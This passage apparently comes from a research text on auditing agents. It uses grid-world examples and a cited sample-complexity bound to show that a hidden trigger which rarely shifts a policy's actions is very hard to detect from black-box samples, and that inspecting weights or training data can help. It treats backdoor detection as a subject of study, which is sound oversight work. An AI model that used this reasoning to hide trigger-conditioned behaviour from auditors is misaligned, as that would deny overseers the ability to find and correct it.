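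Auditing can be easy even when the near-optimal set is large. On the five-by-five grid with a single start, there are 70 shortest paths, but an auditor can find out which one a deterministic agent follows with eight queries. The auditor asks for the agent's move in the starting cell, then in the cell that move leads to, and so on until the goal. The first answer rules out 35 of the paths. On an eight-by-eight grid, 14 queries are enough to pick out one of 3,432 paths.

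Auditing is easy on the grid because a single response can rule out many candidates, but it is hard when there are many distinct candidates and almost all of them respond alike to any given query. The grid's eight queries identify only the agent's path from the usual start. To learn what the agent would do from every cell, the auditor would have to query all 24.

Real auditors usually see sampled actions instead of exact probabilities, which makes rare differences even harder to detect. Suppose a policy normally chooses an action half the time, and a hidden trigger in one of 1,000 situations would raise this to 54%. The auditor only has to decide whether such a trigger exists, without finding it. Shihab and colleagues showed that the number of samples must grow in proportion to M/β, where M is the number of situations and β is the KL divergence between the normal and the triggered action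 probabilities, about 0.0032 here. With these numbers, their proof implies that an auditor needs at least 277,000 samples to keep the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities at or below one third.

These bounds apply to an auditor who can only observe responses and has no idea where to look. If the auditor has good reason to put 90% of the probability on 50 of the 1,000 corridors, 50 exact queries are enough for 90% success. The training data might provide such a reason, and so might the network's weights if the auditor can inspect them.
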